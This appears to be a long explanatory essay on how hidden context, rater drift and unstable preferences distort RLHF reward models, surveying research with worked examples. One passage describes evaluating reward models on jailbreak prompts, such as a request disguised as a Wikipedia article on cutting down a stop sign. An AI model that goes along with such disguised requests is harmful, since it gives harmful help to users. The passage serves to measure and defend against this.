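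Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards dishonesty, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF has the same problem. In the example with three answers, the 55% who like A best can make it win by claiming to prefer C to B. If they all do so, B's average falls to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 55%.

For this to work, more than 35% of all raters have to lie in the same direction. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to lie. The risk seems larger when a developer collects feedback from the public, since an organised group might care a lot about how a chatbot answers political questions. Switching to another voting rule wouldn't remove the incentive altogether. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every deterministic rule that can elect any of three or more options can be manipulated this way unless it makes one voter a dictator.

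### Could a better method recover the average?

Comparisons don't record how much people care, but a score fitted to them can sometimes still rank answers by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it does when the hidden context adds an independent random amount to each answer's utility, drawn from the same distribution every time. Careless slips might meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because a student's income greatly affects the value of P and hardly affects the value of Q.

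In general, though, comparisons can't recover the ranking by average value, even with only two answers. Suppose every rater values A at 0. In one population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B. Any method that uses only the comparisons must return the same ranking for both, so it will be wrong about at least one.

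*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the standard fit returns a weighted average of users' utilities, with less weight on users whose choices are more predictable. Each user's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ over pairs of answers, where $p$ is the probability that the user picks a given answer from a pair. A user who is equally likely to pick either answer in every pair gets a weight of 0.25, while one who prefers an answer with 95% probability in every pair gets less than 0.05.

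In their formula, the weight of a very opinionated user falls in inverse proportion to the strength of that user's preferences. The user's influence on the fit, which is strength times weight, therefore levels off at a ceiling and doesn't drop to zero. Their conclusion that the fit ends up ignoring the users who care most goes too far.

Aouad and colleagues propose changing the loss to count the comparisons that the scores put in the wrong order. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, most people prefer the answer with the higher average utility in each pair, and the new loss recovers the right ranking. In a test on simulated users modelled on real people, the share of pairs on which the fitted score disagreed with the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%. The change is easy to make because it keeps the single score and the rest of the training procedure.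 But the new loss would still rank Q above P, because the value of the Pell Grant isn't spread symmetrically.

### Why pairs can't reveal who the raters are

A more ambitious approach would be to find the groups behind the data and give each its own reward function. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this is impossible with one two-way comparison per rater, however many raters there are. For example, if half the raters have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all the raters were indifferent.

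Offering a third option can reveal disagreement that pairwise choices don't show. Suppose one group values three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and an equally large group values them at −2, 0 and 2. Raters split evenly on every pair. But if each rater picks a favourite from all three, the middle answer gets only 12% of the choices, whereas indifferent raters would give it a third. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem from econometrics that one choice per rater from three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, provided that utility is a weighted sum of known features and the answers vary enough.

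One experiment tested this on simulated raters with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. A single model predicted the opposed raters' choices with 53% and 51% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The clustering method reached 52% and 55% using pairwise choices, and 58% for both groups using three-way choices. A model trained on much more data, with the true personalities known, reached 76% and 77%. Three-way choices therefore help, but a group's preferences may still be hard to learn from a realistic amount of data, even when unlimited data would identify them.

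The rankings collected for InstructGPT may well have contained this kind of information, but the loss function broke them into pairs and discarded it.

Knowing which rater gave each label also helps. With enough varied comparisons from one person, a developer can fit that person's utility directly, although the number needed grows with the number of features. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second label from the same rater for each comparison allows a partial correction towards the average.

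*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that disagreement in pairwise labels may reflect lasting differences between people, or may arise because people had to choose when they had no preference. An "equally good" option, like the one in the 2017 video-clip experiments, would help distinguish lack of preference from real disagreement.

### How bad can the outcome get?

The impossibility results show that the wrong answer can win, but they don't measure how much users lose when it does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss using distortion, a quantity from voting theory. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means users could end up with half the average utility that was possible.

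In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x) - u(y)))$. The constant $s$ measures how sharply choices respond to utility. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}.$$

For reward-model training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, they prove that the distortion is at most $D(s)^2$.

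| Sharpness $s$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit for any method | Upper limit for reward-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More consistent users make things worse because their choices show which answer they prefer but not how strongly. When users are less consistent, someone who slightly prefers an answer will sometimes pick the other one, so the percentages also reflect how much people care.

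The lower limit comes from a population much like the students in the Pell Grant example. Suppose $s = 5$, 1% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 99% value A at 0 and everything else at about 0.004. Users then split evenly on every pair of answers, so no method can pick out A from their choices except by luck, even though A's average utility is 2.5 times that of any other answer.

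When training limits how far the language model may move from its starting point, the guarantee for reward models gets much worse, because the distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve a third answer, C, that the language model almost never writes. The reward model is fitted mainly to score C correctly, and it ranks A and B in the wrong order. The language model can't move far enough to write C, so training leads it to write the far worse of A and B. If the developer also chooses the answers in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit at any given $s$. The distortion of Nash learning, the game-based method of Munos and colleagues, stays at $D(s)$ in all these settings.

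This is a better argument for Nash learning than the modest experimental gains so far, but it concerns the worst case. The exponential result requires comparisons between answers that are very different from what the starting model writes. Developers often collect comparisons on the model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can be in that case. They also don't estimate the distortion of any deployed chatbot.

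### Detecting hidden context in real data

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to find hidden context without knowing what it is. In distributional preference learning, the model predicts a range of utilities for each answer. In one version it gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

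where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another version, it spreads probability over ten fixed utility levels. A wide range should mean that the answer's value depends on something outside the text. Comparing the variation between answers with the variation within them gives a figure like the $r^2$ of ordinary regression, the share of variance in utility that the text explains.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. Each item is a conversation with two possible final replies. For half of the items, raters chose the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves receives no information about which objective produced each label.

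The first attempt didn't work as planned because the prompts revealed the objective. Most prompts in the helpful half were ordinary requests, while most in the harmless half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the reward model learned to judge each kind by its own objective. So the researchers picked half of the data at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel it for the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 labelled for the original objective, it agreed with the human raters 63% of the time. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the context is hidden, whereas much of the context was visible in the text of the dataset Anthropic released.

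After the relabelling, the explained variance fell as expected. It was 0.89 for helpful labels alone and 0.77 for harmless labels alone, but 0.53 for the two combined. The version with ten levels showed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. The two versions give quite different values for the same data, so explained variance is better for comparing datasets than for measuring how much context is missing in absolute terms.

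The researchers then collected pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One prompt asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one, and how well it predicted human judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
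|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions judge a reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted range instead of its mean. A reply that is very good by one objective and terrible by the other has a wide range, so it scores badly. The distributional models did worse than the ordinary one without this step. In the best case with it, the share of harmful replies preferred fell by almost half, and helpfulness fell by two points.

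This is promising, though the researchers only compared scores and didn't train a chatbot on them. The method also has the same limits on what it can learn from pairs. If people split evenly between two replies, the replies could be equally good or both controversial. Telling which is true requires comparisons with other replies and an assumption about the form of the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't establish when the predicted ranges are accurate.

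### Somebody has to count the votes

A defender of the single score can reply that this is an objection to having one chatbot for many people. A language model that doesn't know who is asking must give everyone answers from the same distribution, so any way of training it favours some people's preferences over others'. Shirali and colleagues accept this, and note that a shared policy may be better than a personalised one where truth or safety matters.

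If a developer has to combine different people's preferences into one score, the Borda count is a reasonable way to do it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it amounts to converting each person's utilities to percentiles and averaging those. An answer that someone likes better than 90% of the alternatives counts for about 0.9, however strongly they feel about it. This is unfortunate for the low-income students, but it also prevents a small group with extreme views from dominating the result, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. Averaging the utilities themselves would require knowing how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's, and nobody knows how to measure that.

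In the example with 55% and 45% of raters, the Borda winner, B, is arguably the better choice. Answer A wins every majority vote, but 45% of raters put it last, while nobody puts B last. Shirali and colleagues criticize the standard method for settling on medium-length summaries in a similar case, where one group strongly wants long ones, another strongly wants short ones and a third slightly prefers medium. They call this promoting mediocrity, though it could also be called a compromise.

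The defence is weaker on how the votes are counted. Developers usually get the Borda count from the loss function without choosing it, and its result depends on which answers happened to be in the dataset. They could use another rule, for example by first learning the pairwise percentages and then ranking answers by how many others each one beats in a majority vote.

The defence also works only when the hidden context is which person gave the label, because people have a claim to an equal say that careless moments and objectives don't have. In the combined HH-RLHF data, helpfulness and harmlessness each had about half of the votes because there were about as many labels of each kind. A developer who bought twice as many helpfulness labels would get a reward model more tolerant of jailbreaks, without anyone deciding that it should be.

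## Do preferences shift while a person labels many examples in a row?

The hidden context in Lambert and colleagues' own example is time, since a rater's preferences may shift over a long run of comparisons. At least four things could make a rater judge the same pair of answers differently at the start of a job and 500 comparisons later:

- Carry-over. The item a person has just judged affects the next judgement, and the effect soon fades.
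- Learning what to look for. After many answers, a rater notices faults that they missed at first, or settles on what the instructions mean.
- Fatigue or distress. The rater judges less carefully, or differently, because of the state the work has put them in. Rest should undo this.
- Lasting change of taste. The rater ends up wanting something different from what they wanted at the start.

Strictly speaking, only a lasting change of taste is a change in preference. But all four change the labels, which are all the reward model has to learn from, and they call for different remedies, since later labels are better if raters are learning but worse if they are tiring.

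Psychologists have described several ways repetition could change preferences. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, so a rater might warm to a chatbot's stock phrases. In hedonic adaptation, pleasure or annoyance fades as people get used to its source, so praise that won early comparisons might stop winning them. In operant conditioning, which Lambert and colleagues mention as the origin of the word "reward", behaviour that brings a reward becomes more frequent. If a labelling company pays a bonus for matching its reference answers, raters may learn to choose whatever matches. These effects are well established in other settings, but they can have opposite effects on preferences, so we can't infer from them which way a rater's choices will move or how far.

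### The previous item matters a little

Carry-over is the easiest of the four to measure. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for it in existing datasets that online workers had labelled. They modelled each label as

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold} + \text{noise},$$

where $Y_t$ is the worker's label for the current item, $Y_{t-1}$ is the same worker's label for the previous item, and Gold is a reference label, usually an expert's. If workers judge each item on its own merits, $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive value means that each label pulls the next one towards it, and a negative value means that workers tend to alternate.

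In two tasks with yes-or-no labels, workers tended to switch answers from one example to the next. One task was to decide whether a sentence followed from another, and the other was to decide which of two events came first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, $\beta_1$ in the logistic version of the model was −0.17 for the first task and −0.57 for the second. The second figure means that the odds of giving a particular answer were about 43% lower if the worker had just given it. One explanation is the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect even a short run of answers to be balanced.

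The effect went the other way when workers scored the quality of 100 translations in a row on a sliding scale. Among the good workers, a score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by about 0.03 standard deviations. This coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers were settling into the scale. Among workers who had failed the quality checks, it was 0.19 and did not decline. In a fourth dataset, where workers rated the emotions in news headlines, the researchers found no carry-over from one rating to the next after they excluded the workers who agreed least with the experts.

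Translations that followed a poor one received lower scores than translations that followed a good one, and averaging over many workers reduced this difference by only a third. It was 0.18 standard deviations when each translation had one worker's score and 0.12 when it had the average of 15 workers' scores. All 15 had seen the translations in the same order, so they shared the bias. Part of the 0.12 may be chance, since a fixed order also fixes which translations happen to follow good ones. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns the shared bias into independent noise.

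Later reports of order effects are often less systematic. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who felt more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row and tended to score the next texts as less subjective. It also cites order effects in labelling product reviews and hate speech. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), an experiment on how the labelling screen's design affects hate-speech labels, suggests that order and fatigue matter but doesn't test for either. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree, leaves out item order, batch effects and the annotator's mood.

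None of these tasks requires people to choose which of two answers they prefer, and the translation result probably overstates the problem for tasks that do. If a bad item makes a rater more lenient, both answers in the next comparison benefit about equally. In the Bradley–Terry model, this adds the same constant to both scores, which cancels. The yes-or-no results are closer to what happens in paired comparisons, since a rater who has picked the left-hand answer three times in a row may feel the right-hand one is due. But if the software places each answer on the left half the time, this habit adds noise without favouring either answer.

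A change in how much weight a rater gives to different qualities doesn't cancel out when two answers are compared. If a run of rambling answers makes the rater care more about brevity, the shorter answer in the next pair gains an advantage, whichever side it is on.

### Raters learn what they want

Annotators in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) got faster over roughly the first 25 tweets and showed possible signs of fatigue later. The increase in speed doesn't necessarily mean that their choices changed, though.

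*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) gives more direct evidence that standards change. Nine industry practitioners used a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic tests of a language model's output. In most sessions, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners gave the outputs a thumbs up or down and explained their thinking aloud.

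Five of the nine practitioners changed their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. They wanted new criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and they reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first rejected any output containing an item that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether a name that appeared in the tweet only as a hashtag should count, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

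The paper argues that more time wouldn't settle the criteria, because people adapt them to whatever the model produces. That is plausible, but the practitioners had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study couldn't test it. They also graded single outputs. But this kind of change would affect comparisons too, because it alters which faults count. (Whether these people had any preference before they started grading is a separate question.)

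Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, measured drift while studying the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Two of the researchers each labelled the same 1,000 uses of the phrase, mainly as annoying or legitimate, in two batches on different days. Each batch repeated 40 of its early uses later on, without marking them as repeats.

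One annotator gave the same label both times in 76% of cases, and the other in 84%. Few labels changed to or from "annoying". The first annotator switched to it three times and away from it four times, while the second switched to it twice and never away. This is only weakly reassuring, because with the first annotator's seven changes, only a split of seven to none would have been statistically significant.

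The larger changes came between sessions. The second annotator was annoyed by 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, though the rate was roughly flat within each batch. The first annotator's rate was about 11.5% in both batches but 17.9% in a later set, and this annotator reported becoming more sensitive to some uses over time. Repeating examples within a batch could not have revealed these changes. Labelling may not have caused them, since the researchers had analysed the first batch before they labelled the second.

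Zamaraeva and colleagues' study illustrates how taste might depend on repetition. They found that the raters behind preference datasets and open reward models favour the phrase, yet about half of 2026 papers contain a use that annoys a given annotator. They conjecture that a comparison rewards the phrase in a single answer but can't capture its harm over a whole text. For a reward model that scores one answer at a time, the number of times a reader has already met the phrase is hidden context. The study had two annotators, both authors, who judged single sentences, so we can't use it to estimate how much paid raters drift when they compare chatbot answers.

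### Could distress change what raters reward?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort, and that chatbots trained on their choices learn to give such answers. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no data.

Related work gives reason to take this possibility seriously. Reports on content moderation and safety labelling describe repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little psychological support. The same vendors may also assign these workers to preference comparisons. Some comparisons involve prompts about abuse or suicide, so raters could become distressed from this work alone. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

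The hypothesis most directly predicts that raters favour comforting answers more strongly as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires company records, but outsiders could instead run the proposed audit of 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. The auditor would sample at least five answers to each prompt and measure, for example, how much each answer comforts the user compared with how much it directs them to practical help. The hypothesis predicts unusually comforting answers only on the distressing prompts.

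Even if an audit found this pattern, it couldn't identify the cause, because a developer might have deliberately trained the model to show it. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an open language model. Because GPT-4o, not human raters, supplied the preference ratings for Tülu 3, the pilot could show whether the measures work, but not whether human distress had any effect.

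### What a shift does to the score

Suppose that raters prefer A to B 70% of the time in the first half of a project and 40% in the second, with equal numbers of comparisons in each half. The reward model is fitted to the pooled rate of 55%. The last column shows how full optimisation would then change the odds of answering A instead of B, with the penalty constant β at 0.1.

| Labels | Raters who choose A | Score gap, A minus B | Effect on the odds of A |
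|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 0.85 | Multiplied by 4,800 |
| Late | 40% | −0.41 | Divided by 58 |
| Pooled | 55% | 0.20 | Multiplied by 7 |

The pooled gap of 0.20 matches neither phase, and it has the wrong sign for anyone who shares the raters' later view. Whether pooling is a mistake depends on why the raters changed. If people's tastes vary over the day and the chatbot must serve them at all hours, the average is a defensible target. But if the raters had learned to spot a serious fault in A, including the early labels makes the average a less accurate measure of their better judgement.

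The result can be worse if the developer collects comparisons of different pairs at different times. Suppose A is a long answer, B is medium and C is short, and a rater who starts out liking detail gradually comes to prefer brevity. In each phase, the rater's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly:

| Phase | Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A, B, C | **75%** | 75% | 10% |
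| Midway | A, B, C | 60% | **60%** | 31% |
| Late | C, B, A | 40% | 40% | **69%** |

If the developer collects A–B early, B–C midway and C–A late, the dataset contains only the figures in bold. In that dataset, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although the rater's preferences were transitive at every stage. The log odds around the cycle sum to 2.31 instead of zero. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit puts C first (an average win rate of 55%), A second (53%) and B last (42.5%), even though the rater never ranked B last.

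Developers often collect comparisons in batches as their language model improves, so newer answers tend to have newer labels.

Randomising the order fixes most of the problem. If the rater compares every pair equally often in every phase, A beats B 58% of the time, B beats C 58% of the time and A beats C 63% of the time. The fit now ranks them A, B, C, and the cycle sums to only 0.13. It isn't exactly zero because averaging percentages is different from averaging log odds. Randomising produces an even average over the session without recovering the separate phases, so the developer still has to decide whether that average is the right target. It also can't correct for a state that lasts the whole session, such as distress from the previous day.

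According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, shifts average out when raters' states vary independently around a stable preference. The shifts then act like ordinary label noise. Collecting more labels makes this noise less of a problem, but it still shrinks the gaps between scores. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 1.10, and the rater's state raises or lowers the log odds by 0.4, equally often. The fitted gap is then 1.06. If the state moves the log odds by 2 instead, the fitted gap is 0.50. The better answer still scores higher in both cases.

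A shift that mostly goes one way doesn't average out. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters in a changed state, and that state moves the probability of choosing an answer from $p_0$ to $p_0 + \delta$, the pooled probability is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta,$$

however many labels the developer collects. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 20% of labels shift by 15 percentage points. This moves an even split to 53%, which creates a score gap of 0.12. At β = 0.1, full optimisation would turn this gap into a factor of 3.3 in the odds between the two answers.

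Raters who work under the same conditions may also shift together. In this model, that doesn't change the average shift, but it reduces the information in the labels. If raters work in groups of $n$ and their labels have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective number of raters falls by a factor of $1 + (n-1)\rho$. For 1,000 raters who give one label each, in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is again only an illustration, because nobody has directly measured it for preference raters. The standard loss treats all 1,000 labels as independent, so a developer who accepted that assumption would be far too confident in the fitted scores.

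### Finding a shift and correcting for it

A developer can look for drift by showing raters some of the same pairs early and late. The direction of the changes is much more informative than the share of choices that stay the same. Suppose raters choose independently each time. If their preference for A falls from 70% to 40%, they make the same choice twice in 46% of cases, close to the 50.5% expected from a constant 55% preference. But with the falling preference, 42% of repeats switch from A to B and only 12% from B to A, while with the constant preference, just under 25% switch each way.

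Repeating examples can still miss a real change in preferences if raters remember what they chose. One practitioner in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave an output a bad grade they didn't believe in, only to be consistent with earlier grades. A check that repeated examples would have counted those grades as stable.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using timestamps to estimate how long a rater has been working, when they took breaks and how many distressing prompts they have seen recently. The developer would then look for drift that remains after allowing for the topic, the version of the language model and changes in the instructions. Finding none would count against their hypothesis. Datasets often include timestamps but identify raters less reliably. A developer needs both timestamps and rater identities to tell whether raters changed their minds or different raters were working.

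If preferences have shifted, the developer can give some labels more weight than others. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward depend on time and try to estimate its current value. Their method, NS-DPO, is a version of DPO that multiplies the loss for a comparison made at time $t$ by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1},$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison counts about half as much as one made 14 steps later.

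In the example with A and B, suppose each half of the project lasts 50 steps. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the late half gets 93% of the total weight, and the weighted preference for A is 42%, close to the late figure of 40%. However, the weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 100 steps of weighted data are worth about as much as 39 steps of equally weighted data.

Son and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified class of language models, assuming the total drift stays below a known limit and every time step has enough data. Their bound on the loss from imperfect training shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Comparable bounds for constant preferences shrink with the square root, so halving them takes four times as much.

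The tests of NS-DPO used simulated drift and Llama 2, a small open language model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and another the later ones. When the switch came late and most of the labels changed, NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. The gain was over 10 points when a dataset shifted gradually from labels based on helpfulness to labels based on safety, and nearly 10 points when survey answers shifted gradually from American opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. With no drift, the two methods did equally well.

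The experiments show that the method works if there is a large shift and the latest labels are the right ones, but they aren't evidence that raters drift. In the helpfulness and safety experiments, the researchers also set $\gamma$ using the date of the switch, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

They also added the time step to the prompt, which in principle supplies the missing context, but this made no meaningful difference in the survey experiment. The test used a time step later than any in the training data, so the model would have had to extrapolate the trend.

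Giving more weight to recent labels makes sense for opinions that change over months or years, whether because of events or the chatbots themselves. Within one rater's working day, it would help if the rater was still learning the task, but it would favour the least careful labels if the rater was getting tired. To correct for fatigue, the weights should fall with the time since the rater's last break, so the developer has to find out whether the rater is learning or tiring before choosing the weights.

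## Does a label record a preference the rater already had?

A rater's preference can shift only if it already existed. Raters usually see both answers for the first time during the task, so they have to form a preference between them then instead of recalling one. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, a term associated with Paul Slovic's 1995 article.

A preference that the rater forms while answering needn't be a problem for a reward model. Few people know 17 × 24 by heart, but most people who work it out carefully get 408, however the question is phrased. The problem arises when the preference depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the form in which the rater has to answer.

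### One person, two rankings

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic described the classic example, preference reversal, in 1971. People may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Here are two made-up bets, with the lowest price at which someone would sell each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 90% | $10 | $9.00 | $8.50 |
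| Long shot | 15% | $70 | $10.50 | $12.00 |

When this person has to pick one bet, they take the safe one. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the prize, because both are in dollars, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

No single utility function fits both the prices and the choice. The prices imply that the safe bet is worth $8.50 and the long shot $12, but the choice implies that the safe bet is worth more. Together they imply that $8.50 is worth more than $12.

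Repeating either question wouldn't reveal the problem, since the person might give the same answer every time. Similarly, if one developer collected comparisons and another collected grades, they could fit opposite rankings to the same rater's judgements of the same two answers, even though each dataset would look consistent.

### Opinions people don't hold

A person may also answer without having a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same questions on several political issues were only weakly correlated from one survey to the next. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

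In the presentation example, raters chose the sympathetic answer B over the blunt answer A 75% of the time. Each rater might pick B three times out of four, depending on what seemed important at the time. Or half the raters might firmly prefer B while the other half have no preference and choose at random. The reward model learns the same gap either way. Asking every rater twice would distinguish the two cases, because raters would repeat their choice 62.5% of the time in the first and 75% in the second.

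The coin tosses do limited harm, since B still comes out ahead. But raters without a preference may rely on a cue such as length. Suppose half the raters have a preference, and 70% of them prefer the shorter answer. The other half have no preference and pick the longer answer 75% of the time. The shorter answer then wins only 47.5% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks the longer one higher, even though most raters with a preference preferred the shorter one.

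### Do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such responses in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of PRISM pairs and 36% of PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

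The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer more than the other.

The researchers then took the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the language model were all the same, and sorted them by hand into four categories:

| Category | Example | Scores from one rater | Pairs |
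|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misread or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 | 1 |

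Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers discard or downweight non-attitudes, collect constructed preferences more carefully, fix the tasks that produced artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

The categories are useful, but the counts don't show how common each one is, because the sample contains only pairs that a rater had scored inconsistently. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to have a preference. All 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, which almost follows from the definition. So were most factual answers, including a correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. One rater scored that explanation at both 89 and 15, which carelessness would explain as well as the lack of a preference would.

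Raters' scores are also less stable than their choices. A rater who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to a rude reply on both days, and most reward models learn from such comparisons.

The PluriHarms test of wording used seven pairs of prompts. One of the researchers had judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests. For those three pairs, 71% of paired ratings differed by 15 points or less, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

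The average ratings of the two reactor prompts also differed by 15 points, so this may be less absurd than it looks. The second prompt asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which some raters may have read as an engineering question. If so, raters didn't see the two prompts as equivalent.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed?

According to the paper's abstract, removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. These results use a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

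$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of prompts the rater scored}}.$$

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most raters had an average ratio below 1.

This measure compares a rater's scores on different prompts about the same theme, rather than on repeats of one prompt, and those prompts can differ a lot in how harmful they are. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 counts as perfectly consistent, while one who gives 20 to a question about avoiding risks and 95 to a request for instructions counts as inconsistent, even though the second rater may have thought harder about each prompt. The ratio may therefore partly measure how finely people distinguish between prompts.

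The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% comes from a simulation. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, the label flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together, these 28 flips are 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the published figure may count both kinds. If so, filtering out the less consistent half flips about 11% of labels.

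That is still a lot of labels for a data-cleaning choice to change. But the change doesn't show that the excluded raters lacked preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Choices swapped in secret

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone else changes their choice. Wu borrowed the method from studies of choice blindness, in which people pick the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice while looking at the face they rejected. In the original face study, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

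Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. On four of the 20 trials, the page where participants explained their choice displayed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The answer they had chosen was no longer visible. Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

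Participants who missed the swap may still have had good reasons for their original choices, so the experiment doesn't show that those choices were arbitrary. They chose before the swap, with both answers in front of them. To notice the swap, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked and trust their memory over what the page showed.

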